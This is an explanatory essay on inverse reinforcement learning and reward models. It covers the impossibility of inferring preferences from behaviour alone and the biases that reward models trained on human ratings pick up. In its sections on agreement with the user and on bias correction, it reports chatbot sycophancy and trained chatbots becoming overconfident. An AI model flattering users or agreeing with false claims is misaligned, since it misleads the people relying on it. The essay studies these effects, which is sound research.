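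Suppose a person comes to a fork in the road every morning and always goes left. At least four pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right | How to help this person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Keep the left path clear |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Steer the person right |
| Fixed habit: goes left whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Do nothing, since both ways are equally good |
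| Misinformed: wants the bakery and wrongly thinks it is on the left | 0 | 1 | Say where the bakery is |

Watching the person at other forks doesn't rule out any of these explanations. If the person turns right at some forks, the observer learns a more complicated policy, but the person may still be rational and rewarded for following it, anti-rational and penalised for following it, or acting out of a more complicated habit.

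Behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from biases, because for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that policy. A machine acting on the person's behalf can't avoid the problem by choosing a cautious policy. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its shortfall from the best achievable reward at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall.

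IRL involves a milder ambiguity even when the observer knows the planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the family of reward functions that lead to the same behaviour under the Boltzmann formula. Starting from any member *r*, the others are

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s')\big]$$

where Φ assigns any number to each situation, *s′* is the next situation and γ is the discount. The extra terms move reward to earlier or later points on a path without changing which path is best. Someone who climbs a hill might get all the reward from the view at the top, or some of it from each step. Rawat and Rust call this kind of ambiguity a challenge for economics and machine learning alike, but an observer can reduce it by watching the person in different environments. If someone installs a cable car, a person who only wants the view will take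 it. With an unknown planner, a change of environment need not help, because the planner could prescribe anything there.

Assuming that people are perfectly rational doesn't solve the problem if their beliefs are unknown. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, report a proof that any deterministic behaviour is the single best way to pursue some goal, given some beliefs. For example, the person at the fork might believe that going right even once would ruin all chance of success. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an explanation is ever useful, but their framework cannot yet rank it below a better one.

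### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

Many theories fit any set of facts, and scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler theories doesn't rule out an anti-rational commuter who hates going left, even though that explanation seems contrived. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

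Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour is a million bits long. Applying the planner to the reward function in any fitting pair also reproduces the behaviour, so if that step takes 50 bits, no fitting pair can be shorter than 999,950 bits. The fixed-habit pair needs the million-bit program, an instruction to ignore rewards and a reward of 0 for everything. The last two might add 100 bits, so this pair is at most 150 bits longer than the simplest fitting pair. The same reasoning applies to a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, combined with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, and to the anti-rational version of that pair.

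They also prove that a person's reward function is about as simple as its exact opposite. If the sign of every reward is reversed and the planner reverses it back before planning, the behaviour stays the same and the program is only slightly longer.

Even a small difference in complexity can matter a lot, because the usual simplicity rule halves a pair's probability for each extra bit. A difference of 20 bits favours the shorter pair by about a million to one. The proof guarantees only that the difference is below some constant, which depends on the programming language. A learner using this rule might therefore strongly favour the sensible pair over its opposite, but because of the language rather than anything the person did.

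Armstrong and Mindermann considered several fixes. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes no difference. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone doesn't help, because some of the absurd pairs have a trivial planner, and the fixed-habit pair has a trivial reward function. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would still let an observer explain half of the person's behaviour by habit and the other half by rewards chosen to fit it.

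### What is only argued about human beings

The proofs show that simplicity doesn't pick out the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that simplicity counts against that pair, because a sensible account of a human being would be much more complex than the absurd ones. They give three arguments for this.

One argument that a full account of a person's preferences and biases must be complex is that biases themselves are complicated. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account would have to specify the size of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This argument is weak by itself, since any program that reproduces the person's behaviour must already contain the effect.

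The better argument is that behaviour alone doesn't contain the information needed to classify the effect as a bias. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. People in the same country also disagree about which choices are rational, and even one person's assessment of their own values can change with the order of the questions. An account that separates preferences from biases therefore contains information about whoever made the distinction.

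Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to separate preferences from biases. They accept that this is not a proof.

The conjecture could be false. If people's brains contain something like goals and a planner, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain them too. The sensible pair would then be about as simple as the absurd ones, but the observer still couldn't use simplicity to choose between them.

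### An early attempt to learn biases from data

Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan tested whether a few assumptions would be enough to get around the theorem in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. The study dates from 2019, so its scores are weak evidence of what today's neural networks could do, but one of its results doesn't depend on the quality of the network.

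The team simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids with rewards on seven squares. Some planned perfectly. Others discounted hyperbolically, looked only a few steps ahead, or overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would work. Each type also had a version that made Boltzmann errors. The team trained a neural network to act as the planner, then searched for the rewards that would make it behave as the simulated person had.

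One study assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. That assumption alone can't separate preferences from biases, because a planner that minimises reward can also plan the same way everywhere. The study therefore added one of two other assumptions. In one version, the learner was given the rewards behind 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. The other version assumed that people are close to optimal, so the network began as an imitation of a perfect planner and was then adjusted by training.

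The table shows the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards, averaged over all the simulated people. The last column shows how often the learner predicted the moves of a person who planned perfectly, on new grids with the walls in different places.

| Where the planner came from | Share of available reward | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
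| Assumed to be optimal | 67% | 61% |
| Assumed to follow the Boltzmann formula | 80% | 60% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 90% | 62% |
| Learned, starting from a perfect planner | 86% | 64% |
| Learned, with neither assumption | 3% | 72% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. The learner with neither assumption predicted behaviour best but inferred almost nothing about what people wanted. A more powerful network would probably predict behaviour even better, but it would be no more likely to infer the right rewards.

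In the rows above it, learning the planner beat assuming the Boltzmann formula by 7 to 10 percentage points. However, the network planned less well than an exact algorithm. For simulated people who planned perfectly, the exact algorithm led to 98 per cent of the available reward, compared with 87 per cent for the network that knew some of the rewards. Shah and colleagues expected better networks to narrow this gap. The simulated people were also mostly close to optimal, as the learner had assumed, and real people may not be.

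### Which errors are harmless

A researcher who can't learn the planner has to assume one, and the assumption will be wrong to some extent. A learner with the wrong choice model can still arrive at a single, well-defined reward function, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that this function may not be the person's own. The practical question is how wrong the model can be before the result becomes misleading.

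In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors various models tolerate. If the aim is only to find the best course of action in the same environment, the Boltzmann model tolerates any pattern of mistakes, as long as the best action is always the one people take most often and they sometimes take each of the others. The raters who were swayed by a confident tone broke this condition, because the tone outweighed the careful answer's true lead of 0.5. If the tone had added only 0.3 to the confident answer's appeal, they would still have picked the careful answer 55 per cent of the time, and the learned reward would have ranked it first.

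The conditions are much stricter if the learned reward has to rank every course of action correctly, not just identify the best one. The only error the Boltzmann model can then contain is a wrong value of β. Suppose a careful answer is really worth 2, a brief one 1.2 and a false one 0, but a bias against brevity makes the learner score the brief answer at 0.8. The careful answer still ranks first. But a chatbot that gives careful and false answers equally often averages 1, so the learner wrongly ranks it above a chatbot that is always brief. A wrong β would have multiplied all three scores by the same positive number, which would not have changed any ranking.

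An all-or-nothing standard like this may be too strict. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures how far apart two reward functions are. An error is tolerable by that measure if it never greatly changes the ranking of policies.

Even the looser condition can fail when a person is short-sighted. In one of the grids used by Chan and colleagues, a person who looks no more than four steps ahead goes to a reward at the bottom without noticing the one at the top. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

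In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan proved that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, a nearly correct model of their behaviour can still lead to a badly wrong reward. Suppose someone setting a dial between 0 and 1 likes low settings but has a bias towards choosing settings extremely close to 1. If the only recorded choice is 1, a learner using the Boltzmann formula will infer that the person likes high settings. The inferred reward is almost as wrong as it could be, even though the formula is wrong about only a tiny part of the dial.

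Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely, since their quirks have to coincide with the recorded actions. For better-behaved people, they proved that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

θ\* is the set of numbers that defines the true reward function, and θ̃ is the inferred set. *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the assumed choice probabilities π̃ are from the real ones π\*, and *c* is a constant that depends on how sharply choices distinguish between reward functions. Halving the error in the choice model halves the upper limit on the error in the reward.

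The proof requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate has improved. The condition can fail even on a three-by-three grid, where moving up may be best when a certain reward is low or high but not when it is in between.

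The team also had ten people play a game in which they landed a spacecraft, and the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-perfect piloting inferred the wrong position. Its estimates improved steadily as the researchers made its model of the players more realistic.

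Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, criticises this work because two reward functions can be close by Hong and colleagues' measure and still be very different in substance. Their proof also assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, though usually many fit equally well, and they don't establish how often log-concavity holds. These objections matter little when the only unknown is the position of a landing pad, but they are serious when the aim is to infer everything a person cares about.

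### Better predictions and worse inferences

Researchers often choose the model that predicts behaviour best, but Steinhardt and Evans give an example of how this can mislead. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but a small error about how the task serves the goal could make it predict fewer days correctly than the first model.

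In another simulation, someone had nine days to write a paper and left it until the last possible day. After six days, a learner that assumed people are rational apart from random errors was very confident that the person didn't care about the paper. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident of this.

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) use a small numerical example to prove that one model can predict behaviour better than another and still be worse at inferring the preferences behind it.

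| | Garden café | Corner bistro | Music bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three diners who want quiet | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Six diners who want company | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Two models make the same predictions about the diners who want quiet. The accurate model predicts that diners who want company go to the bistro a third of the time and to the bar two thirds of the time, which matches what they did. The inaccurate model swaps these figures, so it gives the nine choices a quarter of the probability that the accurate model does.

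Now suppose a learner sees where somebody eats and has to guess what they want, starting from even odds. Both models get the café and the bar right. For a diner at the bistro, the accurate model leaves the odds even, while the inaccurate one gives a two-thirds chance that the diner wants company. Two of the three bistro diners did want company, so the inaccurate model is better here. Over all nine diners, it gives the correct set of answers a probability of 0.148, compared with 0.125 for the accurate model. (Milli and Dragan print a lower figure for the inaccurate model because of a slip in an exponent, but their conclusion is correct.)

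The inaccurate model does better because its error happens to offset another mistake, the learner's assumption that the two kinds of diner were equally common. If the learner had used the correct proportions, with twice as many people wanting company, the accurate model would have done better. The result is therefore a warning about learners that are wrong in several ways at once, which will include any learner that studies real people.

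Milli and Dragan found something similar in data from 60 people who crossed a grid where each of three tile colours was either safe or lost them points. Some played only for themselves. Others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would earn a bonus for the learner's score. A robot then had to infer from each route which colours were safe. For 70 per cent of those trying to teach, a model of teaching described their routes better than a model of someone simply playing well. But the robot did slightly worse with the teaching model, a difference that was not statistically significant. A mixture of the two models fitted the routes far better than either alone but didn't improve the robot's guesses.

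This is consistent with the guarantee Hong and colleagues proved. Their formula gives an upper limit on the reward error, and the actual error can rise while that limit falls, as long as the error stays below the limit.

### What it takes to rule out the absurd pairs

People often agree about what someone wants and when they are making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One example is Shah and colleagues' assumption that people are close to optimal. It rules out the anti-rational commuter, but behaviour can't confirm it, because the anti-rational pair fits the same behaviour equally well.

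This matters less when the assumption needed is uncontroversial. Hardly anyone would object to assuming that commuters don't hate the way they choose to go. But the same theorem covers cases where people do disagree, such as whether Alice's mistake is her order from home or her choice at the doughnut shop's door. A researcher who assumes an answer to that question can't then cite the inferred reward as evidence for it.

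Expressing regret is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. If the commuter says "I meant to go right", they may have wanted to go right, or their planner may include a habit of saying such things. To use regret as evidence of what people wanted, a researcher has to assume that they report it sincerely and that their later judgement carries more weight than the original choice.

Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that people's judgements of their own rationality are stable enough to separate preferences from biases. They cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known problem about gambles, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one of the answers. Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment is better evidence that people can recognise their own mistakes, because its subjects had endorsed the rules beforehand.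 It is also hard to dismiss a smoker's regret as an effect of how somebody asked about it when the smoker has expressed it for years in many settings.

Data on how a person reached a choice can distinguish between explanations that fit the person's behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who has a very strong hand and stays in against an opponent who is betting with great confidence. She may want the money and have judged from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. These two reward functions are opposites, but they lead to the same action. Someone who could observe how she decided would see whether she relied on her cards or on his confidence, and whether she was trying to win or lose.

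Using an agent's decision procedure to separate its preferences from its biases requires an assumption about what the parts of the procedure represent. In a computer program, a variable called "chance of winning" probably represents the chance of winning, but it might not. Brain activity has no such labels. Response times and eye movements are easier to record, but a researcher still needs a theory of what a long pause or a glance at an opponent in a game indicates.

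An observer can also intervene instead of only watching. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which succeeds or fails at a fixed rate. The user learns from the results, but the observer sees only the choices. Suppose two options succeed 60 and 20 per cent of the time, but the user mistakes half of all failures for successes, so that they seem to succeed 80 and 60 per cent of the time. The user will then behave exactly like someone who sees the results correctly and whose options really do succeed at those higher rates. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer cannot tell these two users apart, however many choices they watch. An observer who knew the true rates usually could. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is stronger in this respect, because it allows the observer to know everything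 about the environment.

Biechy and colleagues then let the observer make an option fail several times in a row. A clear-sighted user gives up on the option, while a user with confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against what they already believe, keeps choosing it. If the user starts out confident enough in the option, a limited number of forced failures can reduce the observer's chance of error to any chosen level. The test cannot detect a bias that makes a user overlook some successes but recognise every failure. It is not known whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

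The test works because it considers only two kinds of user, who learn and choose by the same known rules and both want the option to succeed. Someone who enjoys an option whether or not it succeeds would also keep choosing it, and the observer would conclude that this person was biased.

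## What reward models trained on human ratings contain

An observer can mistake a person's bias for a preference. When the learner is a large neural network, the learned reward may also contain biases that don't come from people.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that has to pick up a box big enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always picks the large red one. A reward model can fit these choices perfectly by giving red boxes higher scores. It will then favour a small red box over a large blue one, although the person made no mistake and doesn't care about colour.

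A feature can therefore raise an answer's score for several reasons. Raters may favour it even when it doesn't improve the answer, which is a bias of the raters. It may have accompanied something they wanted, as the red paint did, which is an accident of the data. Its effect may also come from the reward model itself. A reward model is built from a language model, called its base model, that has already learned to predict vast amounts of text. The reward model can carry over associations from that text or exaggerate a weak pattern in the ratings.

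### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, and researchers have often blamed raters for it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset of the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's opinions. They then fitted a version of the Boltzmann formula:

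$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big)$$

Here φ<sub>i</sub> is 1 if answer A has more of feature *i*, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and α<sub>i</sub> is the feature's weight. The formula correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of the choices held back for testing, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. Each feature's effect was small, changing an answer's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24.

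That analysis couldn't show whether raters rewarded agreement when the user was wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer went along with it. The model's judgement matched the majority of three human labellers on 92 per cent of 299 test items.

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
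|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Where the answers differed, the more agreeable one won 59 per cent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 per cent in the last. Part of this preference was reasonable: when users made valid factual claims, the preferred answer was more agreeable about 14 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable, in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But for invalid claims about morals and relationships, the same margin was even larger in Chatbot Arena, at 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Some raters therefore reward agreement with invalid claims, but how much depends on who the raters are and what they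 are asked to do.

Raters who dislike flattery can still produce a reward model that favours it. Suppose 80 per cent of claims are valid, and raters pick the agreeing answer 70 per cent of the time when the claim is valid and 40 per cent when it isn't. They then pick the agreeing answer 64 per cent of the time overall, and a reward model that can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones will score it 0.58 higher. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think real datasets with many valid claims could have this effect, in which case part of the bias would be an unintended result of the mix of claims in the data.

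Sycophancy can also come from scoring rules that don't involve human raters. In a further experiment, the same team trained a small language model using an automated judge. They deliberately chose values that might lead the judge to score agreement highly, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Models whose judge emphasised these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than those whose judge played them down.

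### A liking for typical text

If you ask a chatbot five times for a joke about coffee, you may get the same joke five times. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace this to raters who favour familiar text. They cite psychological findings that people like what they have met before and tend to believe what is easy to read. Their model of the learned reward is

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{base}}(y)$$

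plus noise, where π<sub>base</sub>(*y*) is the probability that the base model would write answer *y*, and α is the weight that raters give to typicality.

They estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and measured how typical each answer was by its average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another, so raters found the more typical answers more helpful.

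Training can magnify this preference. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for straying too far from its base model. If κ is the strength of that penalty, the best policy under the reward above is

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\kappa}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/\kappa}$$

Suppose two jokes are equally funny, but the base model is three times as likely to tell one of them. If α equals κ, the trained chatbot will be nine times as likely to tell it. If α is four times κ, it will be 243 times as likely.

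This is direct evidence about raters because it comes from their own scores. But equally correct answers can still differ in quality. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites findings that improbable text is often incoherent, and that quality falls when text is either very probable or very improbable. Some of the estimated α may therefore reflect a sensible dislike of bad writing. A better test would also match the answers for clarity.

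### Changing one feature at a time

Real answers differ in many ways at once, so in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add a feature, such as list formatting, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that both would have any side effects of rewriting.

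The team made 100 such pairs for each of five features and collected three human judgements on each pair. They then scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection of comparisons.

| What the rewrite added | Reward models scored it higher | People preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| List formatting | 89.5% | About as often |
| Padding | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
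| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Agreement with the user | A little less often than people | About 50% |

The preference for lists was the most striking, and it was also the one on which reward models and people agreed most. They disagreed on about 13 per cent of the pairs of answers testing lists, compared with more than half of the pairs testing jargon and vagueness. The reward models did not favour flattery more than people did, but general chatbots used as judges chose the flattering answer 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

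Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the amount of each feature and which answer was chosen. A correlation of 1 would mean that the answer with more of the feature always won, and −1 that it always lost. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people, so the models clearly tended to choose answers with more of the features, while people tended slightly to choose answers with less. This difference in sign is more important than the difference in strength, which Bharadwaj and colleagues report as the features being nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices.

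To find out where the models' preferences came from, the team examined 2,500 of the training comparisons. When only one answer was a list, the training raters had picked it 65.5 per cent of the time, while the models picked it 89.5 per cent of the time. But when little else differed between the answers, people chose lists as often as the models did. The models seem to have learned a real human preference that other differences between the training answers had partly hidden, rather than exaggerated a weaker one.

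The preference for jargon looks more like an accident of the training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the training raters picked it 54.4 per cent of the time, but later raters mostly rejected jargon when it was the main difference between the answers. This is probably because jargon often accompanies expertise in ordinary answers. The correlation between length and human choices was about the same in the training data as in the new test, so the training raters don't appear to have liked padding any more than the later raters did. This suggests that the model's bias toward length came from the learning process rather than the ratings.

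Excluding ties, the test had about 90 pairs per feature, so the human percentages have a margin of error of up to about 10 points. Three of the researchers judged the vague answers because the questions needed expert knowledge. In the example of a padded answer, the rewrite also replaced plain phrases about exercise with pompous ones about muscles and hormones, so people may have been rejecting the style as well as the length. These problems don't easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 60.1 and 33.7 per cent, but they make the causes less certain.

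### What the base model brings

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open-source reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. The models' vocabularies ranged from about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. The team repeated the test with the "best" and the "worst" thing, and checked whether more common English words scored higher.

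| Question | Models that favoured common words | The same, allowing for how positive each word is |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Common words tend to be positive, which explains much of the preference for them on the "best" prompt but can't explain it on the "worst" prompt, where a positive word is a bad answer. The team suggests that the preference comes from the base model, which learned to expect common words in training. Raters who like familiar text would produce the same pattern, so this test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

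A later experiment traces a different bias to the base model by keeping the ratings the same. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with identical comparisons and settings, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The Llama versions gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom", while the Gemma versions favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The probabilities that the base models gave these words already differed in the same way.

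With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training, then stopped closing about a third of the way through. Roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of it. But the gap between a third base model, Qwen, and the other two didn't close even with that many. Two published reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve the base model's language abilities.

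The raters can't have caused any of these differences, because every version learned from the same ratings. The experiments used one-word answers, and the reward models the team trained were small. The experiments also can't detect preferences that the base models share. If Llama and Gemma both favour common words, their reward models could inherit that preference without differing from each other.

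*Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that training after the base-model stage makes a language model's own writing more predictable, but barely changes how much the model favours predictable writing when it acts as a judge. This suggests that most of that preference was there before the model saw any ratings. The finding concerns language models acting as judges, so it may not apply to reward models that output a single number.

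### Whose bias it is

| Pattern in the learned reward | Likeliest origin | What might correct it |
|---|---|---|
| High scores for lists | Raters | Nothing, if people want lists |
| High scores for agreement | Some groups of raters, and data in which users are mostly right | Other raters, and more cases where the user is wrong |
| High scores for typical text | Raters, perhaps with help from the base model | Matching answers for quality before comparing them |
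| High scores for jargon | Accident of the data | Comparisons in which only the jargon differs |
| Low scores for words that name minorities | Accident of the data | More neutral and positive examples |
| High scores for padding | Learner | Comparisons that penalise padding |
| "Freedom" above "love", or the reverse | Base model | More comparisons, or another base model |

In the 2025 study of one-word answers, some reward models ranked words for minorities, such as "homosexuals", near the very bottom. The study's proposed explanation is that such words appear disproportionately in unsafe answers that raters rejected. A reward model can learn to mark down the word for a group even when raters were rejecting abuse of that group.

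Raters can also respond to things that are not in a reward model's input. *compar:IA* (2026), a report on the French government's site for comparing chatbots, mentions that faster replies may seem more reliable. A reward model trained on the site's votes would receive only the text, so it might learn to give higher scores to the faster chatbot's style when the chatbot's advantage came from its speed.

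These findings limit what a reward model can reveal about people. People preferred the padded answer only a third of the time, so the models' preference for padding doesn't reflect a human bias, craving or false belief. A researcher who modelled it as a human bias, in the way Evans and colleagues propose, would be correcting a mistake that most people hadn't made. The preference for padding is also an exception to Carroll and colleagues' claim that learned rewards reflect a person's cognitive state. Their definition depends on the learning method, so the same raters would have a reward function that favours freedom if the developer started from Llama, and one that favours love if the developer started from Gemma.

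### Removing one bias at a time

The simplest fix is to add training examples. Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing comparisons, added an unwanted feature to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, sometimes mixing in ordinary examples. The models' disagreement with people fell by 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. It fell by 3 points for length, well within the margin of error. It rose by about 4 or 5 points for lists and agreement, which was also within the margin, but a rise is what one would expect from training a model to penalize features it hadn't overvalued.

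Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, edit the network's internal activity instead. They feed a reward model pairs of examples that differ in one feature, such as a confident answer and the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front. The difference between the average activity in the two cases gives a direction *p*, with length 1. Before the network computes its score, they subtract the part of its activity *h* that lies along this direction:

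$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Without the repair, hedging a correct answer cut the accuracy of five reward models by an average of 22.6 per cent. The repair reduced this bias, along with biases about length and answer position. It worked poorly for sycophancy and for a preference for the writing style of particular language models. Those biases seem too entangled with other features to lie along a single direction.

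Successfully correcting one bias may introduce another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot against a reward model, with a penalty for every extra hundred tokens. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell, though its multiple-choice results didn't change. Without the penalty, training didn't change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift.

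Suppose a reward model scores a long, careful answer at 3, a short, overconfident one at 2 and a short, hedged one at 1. A chatbot trained on these scores learns to give the careful answer. If the developers subtract 1.5 from long answers to remove a bias towards length, the careful answer drops to 1.5, and the chatbot gets worse because it learns to give the overconfident answer, which still scores 2.

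Developers may not notice when an attempt to remove a bias from a reward model fails, because they usually test the repaired model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects it, even if the tester knows the true reward. The difference appears only in the answers a chatbot gives after training on the repaired reward. They found that none of 30 published works on reducing such biases reported the evidence needed to confirm success. They recommend using the repaired reward to train at least two different chatbots, or to select among their answers, and then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together.

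### When a longer answer is better

Whether a repair succeeds also depends on whether the feature it targets was a bias. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares a simple length penalty with its own method, which holds fewer than 2 per cent of a reward model's artificial neurons at typical values. The penalty raised one reward model's accuracy from 78 to 85 per cent when the better answer was shorter, but lowered it from 95 to 93 per cent when the better answer was longer. The paper's method avoided that loss, but it changed this reward model's accuracy little in either case.

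They then used both versions to label chatbot training data. An automated judge compared the resulting chatbots' answers with those of a reference model.

| Repair to the reward model | Wins | Wins after adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 37.8% |
| Length penalty | 46.9% | 44.0% |
| Holding some neurons steady | 51.2% | 39.5% |

The length penalty comes last in one column and first in the other. The column where it comes last is the better guide if readers want the extra length; otherwise, the other column is.

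Lamparth and colleagues' definition could settle such cases in principle. It counts a feature as spurious if the true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and all the answer's other features are fixed. But applying the definition requires knowing the true reward, which is what developers are trying to learn. Length is especially hard to judge because longer answers usually contain more, so length and content rarely vary separately.

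Mathematics problems make it possible to separate a reward model's preference for length from its preference for correct answers. Fein and colleagues took school problems and prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a wordier version of the correct answer, nearly three times as long. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whichever version of the correct answer it sees. An older reward model did much better when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer ones did worse with the wordy version, sometimes giving a higher score to the shorter wrong answer. Their developers had trained them on data chosen to remove the preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected. Hardly anyone would defend either pattern, because a correct answer is better than a wrong one at any length.

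Most questions people ask chatbots have no such standard. *compar:IA* says that the effect of style is hard to separate from genuine preference on open-ended questions. For example, people chose lists nearly nine times in ten, which could mean that lists help readers or merely that they look organised.

A study could distinguish these explanations by changing the conditions under which people rate. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) mentions that raters under time pressure may rely on superficial features. If the preference for lists shrank when raters had more time, or after they had tried to use the information in both versions, the preference was probably a shortcut. Researchers could also ask raters for their reasons. In tests with simulated robots, Hwang and colleagues trained reward models on choices paired with short explanations, such as "because it picks up the large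 box". When the test conditions changed, these models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as models trained on choices alone.

People may invent reasons as easily as they construct preferences, so an explanation isn't proof. Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment with lotteries suggests a stricter test. Researchers could ask raters beforehand whether formatting should count when two answers contain the same information, then show them any of their choices that conflict with what they said. Raters who then changed their choices would be treating their preference for the answer formatted as a list as a mistake. It would be hard to call raters biased if they kept choosing the list and could say what it helped them do.

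## How beliefs enter the learned reward

Someone might choose an answer formatted as a list because they believe the list will help them pack for a trip. A reward function learned only from that choice can encode the belief as a liking for lists. Economists faced the same problem long before reward models existed, when they tried to infer from people's bets how likely those people thought various events were.

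### Probability times utility

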